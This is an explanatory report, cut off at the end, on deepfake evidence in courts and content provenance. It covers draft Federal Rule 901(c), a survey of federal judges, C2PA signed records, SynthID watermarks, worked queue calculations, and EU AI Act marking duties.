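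The majority has a point that matching details prove less than they used to, because someone with photographs of a room and a tattoo can have an image generator include both. How much less depends on who had the photographs. A stranger would have struggled to reproduce the Iowa woman's bedroom, but a former partner might have hundreds of suitable pictures. Requiring an expert every time doesn't account for that difference, and the expert's analysis may be inconclusive, as it was in some of WITNESS's cases.

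A claim that a recording was altered can create a lot of work even when it fails. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who was suing a casino after a clash with its security staff said that police and casino footage contained words he had never spoken. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police submitted a declaration from their systems administrator, and the casino company submitted a forensic analyst's report, which the man did not answer. The judge also watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

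Courts can also leave the jury to decide whether a recording is authentic. In a California wiretap case, *United States v. Martinez*, the defendant wanted to inspect the original recording equipment because he believed that the recordings were AI-generated or altered. The judge refused, but left him free to argue this at trial. The ruling avoided a pretrial inspection, but it also meant that jurors might hear an unsupported claim of fabrication.

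### The New Hampshire acquittal

In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer, Jaxen Cole, in the state's first deepfake prosecution. The usual roles are reversed in such a case, because the prosecution claims the item is fake and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that something is AI-generated.

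That may be the reason, but the verdict alone doesn't establish it. Juries don't normally explain acquittals, and they can acquit if they doubt just one essential part of a charge. The jurors might have been sure an item was synthetic but unsure who made it or what that person intended.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee has a working draft of a new rule for deepfake disputes, which it has not approved. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the text. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee. Under the draft, a dispute would go through two steps:

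1. The opponent must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. If the opponent has no such evidence, there is no inquiry and the ordinary rule applies.
2. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If the proponent fails, the jury never sees it.

One sentence in Furman's report says the opponent must prove authenticity at the second step. This is evidently a slip, since the draft rule and its explanatory note both require the proponent to prove it.

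The first step uses the same low standard as Rule 901(a), but for the opposite conclusion. The judge asks whether a reasonable person could find that the item is fabricated, and the answer can be yes even if another reasonable person would find it genuine. Current law gives the judge no special test for such a case:

| What the opponent has | Rule 901 today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim that it is fake | Admitted on the ordinary showing | Admitted on the ordinary showing |
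| Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it fabricated | Still admitted on the ordinary showing | Admitted only if the judge finds it probably authentic |

In the earlier example, the judge who thinks the recording has a 30% chance of being genuine would have to exclude it at the second step. If the judge thought the chance was 60%, they would admit it, and the opponent could still dispute it in front of the jury.

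Once the opponent had met the first requirement, a witness who recognises the voice would usually no longer be enough because, according to the draft note, such a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real. Under this rule, the proponent in *Burnley* would probably have needed more than a witness who recognised the voice if the defendant had first produced some evidence of fabrication.

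The draft covers only "generative" AI. The law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) proposed that wording so that opponents could not use the rule against, for example, security footage that someone had only sharpened with AI. The distinction is harder to apply to a picture like the Minneapolis still, which could be called either sharpened or partly fabricated because enhancement software invented missing detail in a genuine frame. The committee is still asking whether the rule should cover all AI.

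A party challenging a recording would normally have to give reasonable notice before trial of any evidence that it was fabricated. The judge could then settle the dispute without keeping a jury waiting. The challenger would have to find the evidence early, although a judge could excuse late notice if signs of fabrication emerged during the trial.

The draft note also deals with lawyers who seek the liar's dividend by telling jurors that they cannot believe anything they see. Judges can already exclude a general demonstration of how easy fakes are to make, and they can stop lawyers from arguing without evidence that a particular video is fake.

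### What each step would cost

Suppose 100 opponents say that a recording is a deepfake, and 10 of them are right. A forensic examination costs $10,000 and always gives the correct answer. Five of the ten who are right can pay for an examination and use it to meet the first requirement. The other five have neither the money nor any other specific evidence. The table compares the draft with a rule under which a bare accusation obliges the proponent to hire an expert:

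| | A bare claim is enough | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents spend | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Opponents spend | $0 | $50,000 |
| Fakes that an expert examines | 10 | 5 |
| Fakes that reach the jury on the ordinary showing | 0 | 5 |

In this invented example, the draft saves $900,000, nearly all of it for people with genuine recordings. But five fakes go to the jury because the people they harm could not afford to challenge them properly. The saving could be larger in practice, since more opponents would presumably claim a recording was a deepfake if the claim cost them nothing and cost the other side $10,000.

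An opponent would not always need an expert. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Capra proposed a list of facts that could help to meet the first requirement. They include missing file data, inconsistent times, a missing original, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. For example, a defendant might have a boarding pass showing he was in another city on the day of the recording, which he could present at no cost.

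Other facts on the list are harder to obtain. The proponent often controls the original file and the phone that made it, so the opponent may have to ask the court for access and then find someone who can interpret the data. In *Amyda*, police never found the device, so nobody could examine it. A missing original is on Capra's list, but a court might well decide that it was not enough by itself, given everything the woman recognised.

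A defendant in a federal criminal case who cannot afford an expert can ask the court to pay for one, but has to persuade the judge that the expert is necessary. That can be circular, because the defendant may need the expert to find a reason to suspect the recording. People in civil cases generally have no such right, and most deepfake challenges appear to arise in civil cases. Of the 13 federal district and magistrate judges who reported the type of case in a survey this year, nine had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

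The second step can be just as hard on a proponent without money. A woman might have recorded her former husband threatening her. He swears he never said it and offers a high score from a detection app as evidence that the recording is fake. If the judge decides this justifies an inquiry, her own testimony will not ordinarily be sufficient, and she may need to hire an expert to keep a genuine recording in the case.

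The draft leaves open whether a detector's score would be enough. Given what happened with the café video, a score alone probably shouldn't be. The committee is working on a separate draft, Rule 707, that would require people who offer AI output at trial without an expert to show that it is reliable. But its heading refers to evidence "presented at trial", so it may not apply to a score that an opponent uses only to start an inquiry before trial.

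### The survey of federal judges

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked trial-level federal judges about challenges to images, video and audio. Of the 931 judges who responded (45% of those asked), 15 said that a litigant had challenged an item as a deepfake, 914 said that nobody had, and two did not answer the question.

Ten of the 15 had met one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had met two, and four had met three or four. That makes between 24 and 28 challenges over two years. The figure is approximate even for the judges who replied. Researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges mentioned, and two of those had court records from 2022 and 2023:

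- In one, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late for the court to consider it properly.
- One was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip from a video that the court had already admitted, which is hardly a deepfake challenge.
- One was *Hernandez*, where the earlier case ended without any ruling on the false evidence.
- The last had no dispute about evidence in its court file at all.

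Of the judges who had not faced a challenge, 745 (82%) of the 905 who answered the question would want the challenger to make some initial showing before they looked further, which is the draft's first step. Judges who had faced one were more divided. Eight had required such a showing and nine had not, counting two who had skipped the opening question.

Judges disagreed on what a challenger should have to show. Of the 679 who described a requirement, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and only 3% wanted an expert. Another 35% would accept an argument that gave good reason for suspicion. The draft rule requires evidence, so it would be stricter than what this last group would accept. It could therefore make challenges harder for poor litigants in some courtrooms, even though most judges support the idea behind it.

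The survey covered only challenges that litigants had raised, so it cannot count fakes that nobody noticed. Suppose opponents notice and challenge half of 100 fabricated recordings one year. The next year there are 200, but they are better made and opponents challenge only a quarter. Both years produce 50 challenges, but the number of unchallenged fakes rises from 50 to 150.

People who appear in a fake know what they said and did, so they should catch some fakes that other viewers would miss. This knowledge helps less when the recording shows a stranger or an empty street, or when a lawyer advises against making an accusation the client cannot prove. Some disputes also end in a settlement or an oral ruling and leave no written record.

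State courts may see more fabricated evidence than federal courts. A Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images, according to Brinsa. Judge Yew told NBC News, in an article the agenda book reproduces, that she knew of no central place where courts could report deepfakes. She thinks AI-generated or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. She may be right, but the difference can't be measured without a central record of cases.

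### The October meeting in Boston

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel of technical and legal specialists. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images, according to Brinsa. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material, and that producing such output now takes little time or money.

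Epoch Times' *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) gives a weaker version of OpenAI's warning, that researchers may never find a scientific method for identifying AI videos. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports the companies' concerns and the survey's count of 15 judges.

The panel also included two academic specialists, Hany Farid of Dartmouth and V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern, as well as James Horan of NIST, a forensic expert witness and a litigation specialist from the federal defenders. Brinsa notes that coverage focused on the industry's warning, but he does not report what the independent panellists said either, so it would be a mistake to treat the companies' view as the panel's conclusion.

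Norder's statement fits the tests described earlier, in which people did poorly, although they could still spot the output of some generators. Anderson's prediction covers all future methods, so it is much harder to support. Both work on labelling AI content, which gives them relevant expertise, but their companies may also benefit if courts come to depend on labels.

The draft rule could still work even if Anderson is right. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight facts on Capra's list concern what someone can see or hear in the item. The others concern the file's history, the people who handled it and evidence from elsewhere. Forgers can also fake some of these, such as the date in a file, but doing so does not change where the defendant was that day.

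The committee does not seem to have decided at the meeting to go ahead with the AI rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" them, amid worries about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The supervising committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*.

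### Waiting or acting now

The committee considered an earlier version of the rule in November 2024, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts, and chose to keep the draft in reserve. In May 2026 it again decided against an amendment for now, mainly because courts had dealt with so few deepfakes. The October meeting was meant to examine whether the AI rules were needed and, if so, how to make them workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

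Evidence beyond the small number of cases supports waiting. Without a new rule, the Iowa courts rejected an unsupported deepfake claim in the way the draft would require. Ten of the 15 judges who had encountered a challenge opposed an amendment, while 55% of the others favoured one. With only 15 judges, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that judges with this experience feel helpless. Jonathan Mayer, a former chief AI officer at the Justice Department, told NBC News that he and his colleagues had generally found existing law sufficient, though he warned that this could change quickly.

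Federal rules take years to change. If the committee had approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. A one-year delay presumably moves that to December 2029. According to Brinsa, Furman said a one-year delay was reasonable to get the rule right. In 2024, Delfino was already complaining that judges would have to wait three to five years for the tools they needed, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. She wanted judges rather than juries to decide authenticity.

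Capra's answer to the dilemma was to publish the draft for comment while continuing to watch the courts. The committee could withdraw the draft a year later if few deepfakes had appeared, and would have lost little time if many had. This seems the better course because publication doesn't commit the committee to anything, and comments from defenders, family lawyers and forensic examiners might show how much the first step would cost people without money.

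The strongest reason to prepare a rule is that its second step would let a judge exclude a recording merely because credible evidence makes it look more likely fake than real. Rule 901 does not allow this, although courts can already turn away bare accusations. The New York decision is a weaker reason because a federal rule would not bind New York's state courts, though they might choose to follow it.

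### Canada and Louisiana

*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfake evidence and more accusations that real evidence is fake. The Canada Evidence Act sets a standard much like Rule 901(a). Someone offering an electronic document needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. The Canadian Judicial Council published guidelines on AI in 2024, but these mainly concern how courts themselves use it.

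Guidance is quicker to write and revise than a rule, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. American judges also have a short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, which advises them to ask where suspicious evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. These questions take very little time to ask. But guidance cannot raise the standard of proof, so a judge who gets unsatisfactory answers may still have to let the jury see the item.

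Louisiana has made lawyers responsible for more of the checking. Under a 2025 change to its code of civil procedure, a lawyer must use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it to a court. The duty applies even if the other side suspects nothing, so it might catch fakes that would never appear in a survey of challenges to evidence. It also helps opponents who cannot afford an expert, because the lawyer offering the evidence has to check it first.

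A duty on lawyers to check recordings adds work to every case that includes one, even though the great majority of recordings are real. The extra work need not be much if lawyers only have to ask the client for the original file and check its date and device. Such a check could have revealed the iPhone 6 in *Mendones*. It would be less likely to expose a client who had prepared a consistent story and a matching file, and the duty does not apply to people who represent themselves.

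## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A lawyer who asks for the original file can read the date and device stored in it, but anyone with ordinary software can change both. Two newer kinds of evidence are harder to alter. C2PA Content Credentials are records of a file's origin that a camera or program signs, and Google's SynthID is a watermark embedded in the picture or sound. Software reads both automatically, so sorting a long queue of files could take very little staff time.

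### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for these records. Making one takes four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes statements about a file. They can cover when and where it originated, what edits a tool made and whether AI did any of the work.
2. The tool computes a hash of the content, using an exact hash instead of a perceptual one so that any alteration will show.
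3. The tool signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that outsiders do not have. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.
4. The tool usually embeds the record in the file. If another program that supports the standard later edits the picture, it adds its own signed record and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient".

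A checker's software recomputes the file's hash, compares it with the signed one, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the checker learns who signed the file, what the signer stated about it, and that nobody has changed it since.

The reliability of a signed record depends on who signed it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity behind the signing key, because an unknown program can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Even an honest signer can vouch only for the file, not for the scene it shows, so a camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged accident.

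The history may also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the record won't mention the crop. When a program that does support the standard next signs the file, its signature implicitly covers the crop. The record also doesn't usually contain the source pictures used to make an edited one, so a checker has to rely on the editing program's note that it verified them at the time.

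Records are also easy to lose, since taking a screenshot creates a new file without the record. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find it.

### How SynthID places and reads a mark

The SynthID watermark survives many of the changes that remove a signed record. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Google DeepMind built for pictures. It uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The encoder adds the mark by slightly changing the pixel values of a finished picture. The decoder scores how likely any given picture is to contain the mark.

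The developers train the networks on pictures that they crop, compress or otherwise alter at random. Call the original picture x, the marked version f(x) and a random alteration τ. Training then minimises the average of

(decoder's error on τ(f(x)), which is marked) + (decoder's error on τ(x), which is not),

while keeping the visible difference between x and f(x) below a fixed limit. A looser limit would allow a mark that survives more damage, but people would start to notice it.

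The decoder's score needs a cut-off, as a detector's does. To set it, the developers score many unmarked pictures and choose a level that only a small share of them exceed. If that share is 0.1%, the decoder will wrongly identify about one in every 1,000 unmarked pictures as marked.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of alteration. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The best of seven rival systems found 90.62% in the first test. Detecting a deliberately added signal is far easier than detecting the accidental traces left by AI generation. The best detector in *LAION-Mobile*, which had to rely on such traces, caught 13.5% of modern fakes while flagging 5% of real photographs.

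Google's own researchers produced these results, which cover everyday changes, not deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. OpenAI, which has adopted SynthID, warns that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark unreadable.

They call an unmarked picture that reads as marked a "false positive". That matches the meaning used here if the picture is real. If it came from a generator that adds no mark, the reading is wrong but the conclusion that AI made the picture is right. At a rate of 0.1%, up to 13,900 of the 13.9 million unique images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 would be false positives, compared with 139,000 for the detector with a 1% error rate considered earlier. An agency with that many real images would want a stricter cut-off.

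### The checking tools

Google used to offer its SynthID Detector only to testers such as journalists. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google is now opening the tool to everyone. The Detector reads watermarks in images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. People can also ask about a file in Gemini, Search or Chrome. Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel* reports more than 50 million checks in the Gemini app.

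Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to reply. The reply may therefore combine a reliable reading of the watermark with a chatbot's opinion, and a fact-checker should quote only the reading.

In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images and opened a public page that checks for both SynthID and a signed record from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that in July it added audio and a way for other programs to run checks automatically. Checks are free within limits, and newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits.

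It does not handle video, according to a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) guide for journalists. OpenAI has since discontinued its video generator, Sora, so this limitation mainly affects old clips still circulating.

Text is much harder to mark. For users in the European Union, where the law now requires marking, ChatGPT chooses among possible words according to a secret pattern. A detector with the key to that pattern checks whether a passage follows it more often than chance would explain. In OpenAI's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text and recognised 69.0% of marked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI has since strengthened the weaker marks. Short passages, including many hoax posts, usually contain too few words for a reliable result. OpenAI limits the detector to approved institutions that study the technology, so newsrooms can't use it for daily work.

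All these tools can confirm a mark much more firmly than they can rule out AI. When OpenAI's page finds nothing, the picture may be a genuine photograph, or another company's model may have made it. An OpenAI product may also have made it without adding a signal, or the signal may have been lost when someone edited or shared the picture. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, says to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the item.

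A fact-checker who has to try five tools on every clip will often skip some, so the number of separate tools matters too. OpenAI's policy counsel told the federal evidence committee in October that each company has its own watermarking system. That is less true today, because OpenAI now uses Google's system and one detection tool can cover several companies.

### Time saved in the 10,000-item queue

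In the earlier example, staff have time to examine 1,000 items from a queue of 1,000 real and 9,000 synthetic ones. If 80% of the synthetic items carry a readable mark, software can set aside those 7,200, leaving 2,800 items, of which 1,000 are real. The real share rises from 10% to about 36%, so staff who examine 1,000 of the remaining items at random will reach about 357 real ones instead of 100.

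If only 20% carry a readable mark, software sets aside 1,800 and staff reach about 122. In general, if a share m of the synthetic items carries a readable mark, staff reach

1,000 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000 × (1 − m)).

The last column of the table shows how many examinations would find the same number of real items without marks.

| Synthetic items with a readable mark | Items left | Real share | Real items staff reach | Examinations needed without marks |
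|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 8,200 | 12% | 122 | 1,220 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 18% | 182 | 1,820 |
| 80% | 2,800 | 36% | 357 | 3,570 |
| 95% | 1,450 | 69% | 690 | 6,900 |

At 80% coverage, marks save 2,570 examinations. If each takes an hour, that is well over a year's work for one person. The gain grows faster as coverage improves, and going from 80% to 95% helps more than going from nothing to 80%. At the 0.1% error rate, software would wrongly discard only about one real item, compared with 50 for the good detector in the first example.

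A synthetic item has a readable mark only if the generator added one, the mark survived sharing, and the office has a tool that reads it. If 80% of synthetic items start with a mark, 90% of those marks survive, and the office can read 70% of the surviving marks, only about 50% of synthetic items have a readable mark.

It isn't clear which row is closest to a real queue. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports Google's count of more than 100 billion marked images and videos, but doesn't express it as a share. The closest figure to a share is from the Full Fact study, in which a watermark or written label helped with 36 of 112 checks, or 32%. At that rate, staff would reach about 141 real items. The 32% figure may be out of date, because Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues stopped collecting checks in March 2026, before OpenAI began adding SynthID. It also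 comes from published checks, which probably favour fakes that were easy to expose.

### People who avoid marks

The table assumes that people will keep using the same generators once marks become common. But someone who wants to deceive has a reason to switch to one that doesn't add them. Wu and colleagues list several capable image models whose developers publish the model files, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1. Anyone with a suitable computer can run such a model privately, and the developer can't control what it produces. According to the IWF, offenders who make child abuse images already prefer such models.

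Suppose marks cover 80% of the synthetic items, and half the people who made the marked ones switch to a generator that doesn't add marks. The marked share falls to 40%, and staff reach 156 real items instead of 357.

The switch also changes what kind of fake gets through. Suppose the 7,200 marked items are mostly jokes and careless hoaxes that staff could dismiss in five minutes each, while the other 1,800 come from determined forgers and take two hours each. Checking the marked items would take 600 hours, and checking the unmarked ones would take 3,600. A tool that detected every mark would then remove 80% of the fakes but only 14% of the work.

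Still, many people who cause trouble with AI images make no effort to hide the images' origin. The teenagers who sent their parents pictures of a homeless intruder used whatever app they had, and one creator of a fake Tel Aviv missile clip published the prompt in the caption. Marks added by the popular apps should catch a lot of this material, and saving 600 hours is worthwhile. For a police unit or a news desk covering a war, though, the share of fakes that carry a mark is a poor measure of the time saved.

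Determined people may also attack the marks. Elmas cites research in which attempts to remove or forge a related kind of signal succeeded in over 80% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Attackers seldom know a company's private system that well, so the figure is close to a worst case.

If someone removes the watermark from a fake, staff may still catch it by other means. Forging a watermark could do more harm. If a genuine recording of guards beating someone carried a false AI watermark, the guards' lawyers would have much better support for calling it fake than a detector score would give them, and software might set the recording aside before anyone watched it.

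### What platforms keep and show

A platform may strip a file's signed record when it processes an upload, fail to look for a watermark, or find either one and show users nothing. An audit has to measure these failures separately, by posting files with known watermarks and signed records, downloading them again, and noting what remains and what label appears.

Suppose an auditor posts 100 AI-generated pictures to a platform, each with a signed record of origin and a watermark. When the auditor downloads them, 80 have lost the record, five have lost the watermark, and the platform has labelled 40. A fact-checker with a watermark reader could still identify 95, but an ordinary viewer would see a warning on only 40. What stays in the file matters more than the label for reducing a fact-checker's work, but labels have more effect on how many worried people call the police.

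In June 2026 the Vancouver police posted the same picture on X and Facebook. It appeared with a "made with AI" label on X but no label on Facebook, according to Steacy (2026), in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*. It is unclear whether X found a signal in the file or the police added the label themselves. One picture cannot show how often platforms differ, but Facebook users could not tell from the missing label whether AI had altered this one.

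### The Vancouver drug photographs

The picture accompanied a statement about arrests around a busy transit station in East Vancouver. The police said they had made nine arrests in 24 hours and seized 114 grams of drugs, $3,000 in cash, a samurai sword and several knives. Some $50 bills in the picture appeared to have "20" printed on them, and one person commented, "Hey so are we faking evidence now?"

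A police spokesperson told CTV News that the department had used software to remove the names of the accused. The department took the picture down and posted the original, cropped to hide the names.

The label on X was correct, but some viewers concluded much more from it than it supported. The department said AI had edited a photograph of a real seizure. A watermark reader would not have resolved the question, because a watermark shows that an AI tool processed a picture but not how much the tool changed. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own results.

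A signed record might have shown more, for example that the file began as a photograph and that someone then erased part of it. It might not have included the changes to the banknotes, since the person editing the picture presumably didn't know the software had made them. Comparing the picture with the original was the best way to find those changes. Even the original did not satisfy everyone, and one X user quoted in Saleem (2026), *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*, asks whether the police are now claiming that this is the "real" photo.

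A similar edit in New Zealand made a stolen guitar look like a cheaper model. In September 2026 Auckland police posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, which they described as a Fender worth $4,299. The picture showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters valued the guitar at $600. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reports that a staff member had used AI because the original looked too blurry, and that the software added the wrong logo, though the guitar, the theft and the recovery were real.

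Cases like these undermine the queue calculation, which assumes that every synthetic item shows an event that never happened. Suppose 5% of the 7,200 marked items are edits of genuine photographs that show real events or people in danger. Setting all the marked items aside would leave those 360 edits unexamined, slightly more than the 357 real items that staff reach as a result. An office that looks for abused children could not accept that, so it could use marks to decide what to ask next, such as whether an original exists and who has it, but not to close a file.

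In the queue where 80% of fakes are marked, an unmarked item is still 64% likely to be synthetic. People can also use an openly marked fake to make a false claim, as in the Chongqing bridge hoax.

### Signing real recordings

Camera and phone makers can have their devices sign genuine recordings as people make them. This is harder for a forger to get around than a system that marks fakes, because a forger can simply leave the mark off but would need a valid signature from a trusted device to pass a fake off as a signed recording.

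A signature made at capture can also expose some deceptions that involve no AI. People shared genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as a strike on Israel. A watermark detector would not have flagged it because the footage was real, but a signed capture date would have shown that the caption was false, if the record had survived six years of reposting.

Suppose cameras have signed 30% of the 1,000 real items in the queue, and none of the fakes has a valid signature or a mark. Staff examine the 300 signed items first. They spend their other 700 examinations on the 9,700 unsigned items, of which 700 are real, and find about 51 more real items. The total is 351, almost the same as when 80% of the fakes are marked. Signing takes 300 labels here, compared with 7,200 for marking, because real items are scarce. In a queue with few fakes, marking would need fewer labels.

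But signing helps only the people who can do it:

| Real items that carry a signature | Real items staff reach | Chance that staff open a real unsigned item | Synthetic share of unsigned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 351 | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 617 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 901 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

As more real items carry signatures, the overall figures improve, but a witness whose phone does not sign is worse off. With no signatures, an unsigned item has a one in ten chance of being real. When 90% of real items are signed, that chance falls to about one in ninety. At 95%, more than 99% of unsigned items would be synthetic, so staff who used the 99% threshold from the first example could justify discarding all of them, including 50 real ones.

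Marking fakes helps all real items equally, whatever device recorded them. When software removes 80% of the fakes, the chance that staff open any given real item rises from 10% to 36%. Using both methods also helps. With 80% of fakes marked and 30% of real items signed, staff open about 496 real items, and each unsigned real item has a 28% chance of being opened.

### People whose devices do not sign

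C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less. Yet its own explainer includes the question of whether readers should distrust media without Content Credentials, and the answer begins with "Maybe." As the table shows, once most honest people sign, a missing signature becomes evidence of a fake, even if C2PA doesn't intend this and nobody adopts a rule against unsigned files.

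The people left out are unlikely to be a random group, and probably include those with old or cheap phones and those who receive a clip through a messaging app that has stripped its data. Old recordings also lack a signature from the moment of capture, and nobody can add one later.

Some witnesses may have good reason to avoid signing. The core standard doesn't require a person's name, but extensions can add one, and a record may include where and when someone filmed. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights defender films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes information that could identify the defender. The organisation can then vouch for the edited version by signing it, and C2PA expects a verified record to improve the chances that a court will admit the footage. This works for a witness who has a signing device and knows an organisation to send the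 file to, but the prisoner with a smuggled phone may have neither.

An office can avoid pushing these people down the queue if signatures save enough time. In the table, a signed item takes as long to examine as any other. If each took only a tenth as long, the 900 signed items would take as much time as 90 ordinary examinations. That would leave 910 examinations for the 9,100 unsigned items, so a real unsigned item would have a one in ten chance of being examined, the same as before anyone signed. If signed items took longer than that, the faster service for people with newer cameras would partly use time that would otherwise have gone to everyone else.

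A tenth may be realistic for a fact-checker, who can skip much of the work of establishing when and where someone filmed a clip. It seems optimistic for police, because a valid signature on a photograph of a frightened child doesn't show who the child is.

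## What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union, California, China and India now require companies that offer AI generators to mark at least some of what these systems produce. Camera makers can mostly still choose whether their devices digitally sign recordings. Investigators are more directly affected by the laws on what companies must include when they report child abuse images, and on who may test whether a model can make such images.

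### Who must mark and who must label

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. Under Article 50, providers must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic images, video, audio and text, and give people a way to detect it. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use the output. Deployers who make a deepfake must label it as artificial in a way that people can see or hear, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

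The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The Commission reads "deepfake" broadly enough to cover any subject that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge counts even if nobody is in it. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

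Most of the hoaxers in the earlier cases would not have had to label anything. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, and the Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media. A teenager who sends his parents a picture of an intruder can therefore leave off the label, although the company behind the app must still mark the file. Platforms that only pass on other people's content also have no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but stripping them does not violate the article.

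Providers need not mark minor edits such as cropping, sharpening, removing noise or blurring faces. They must mark an edit that adds or removes a person or object in a way that changes the meaning. The still image from Minneapolis doesn't fit clearly into either category, because someone apparently wanted to sharpen it but the software removed an agent's head. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment.

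Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are exempt from both marking and labelling. Satirists and film-makers must still disclose deepfakes, but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

A provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, while a small app developer with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000. The lower limit protects start-ups but also makes ignoring the law cheaper for developers of the small, obscure apps that a hoaxer might choose.

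### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, as listed in EUR-Lex, its legal database. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The regulation postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems, but gave providers only four more months to start marking AI-generated content, and only for generators already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

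| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies, and providers of newly launched generators must mark output at once |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of older generators must mark output too, and a ban on some sexual-image generators begins |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

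The AI Act now bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A Polish report from the same day, iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), also describes the ban.

All of Article 50 is therefore in force, but the duty to mark output from older generators took effect only a few days ago. Nobody has to add marks to files made before 2 August, so the clip of a burning aircraft carrier that had circulated since March can lawfully remain unmarked, even if people keep sharing it.

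### The code of practice

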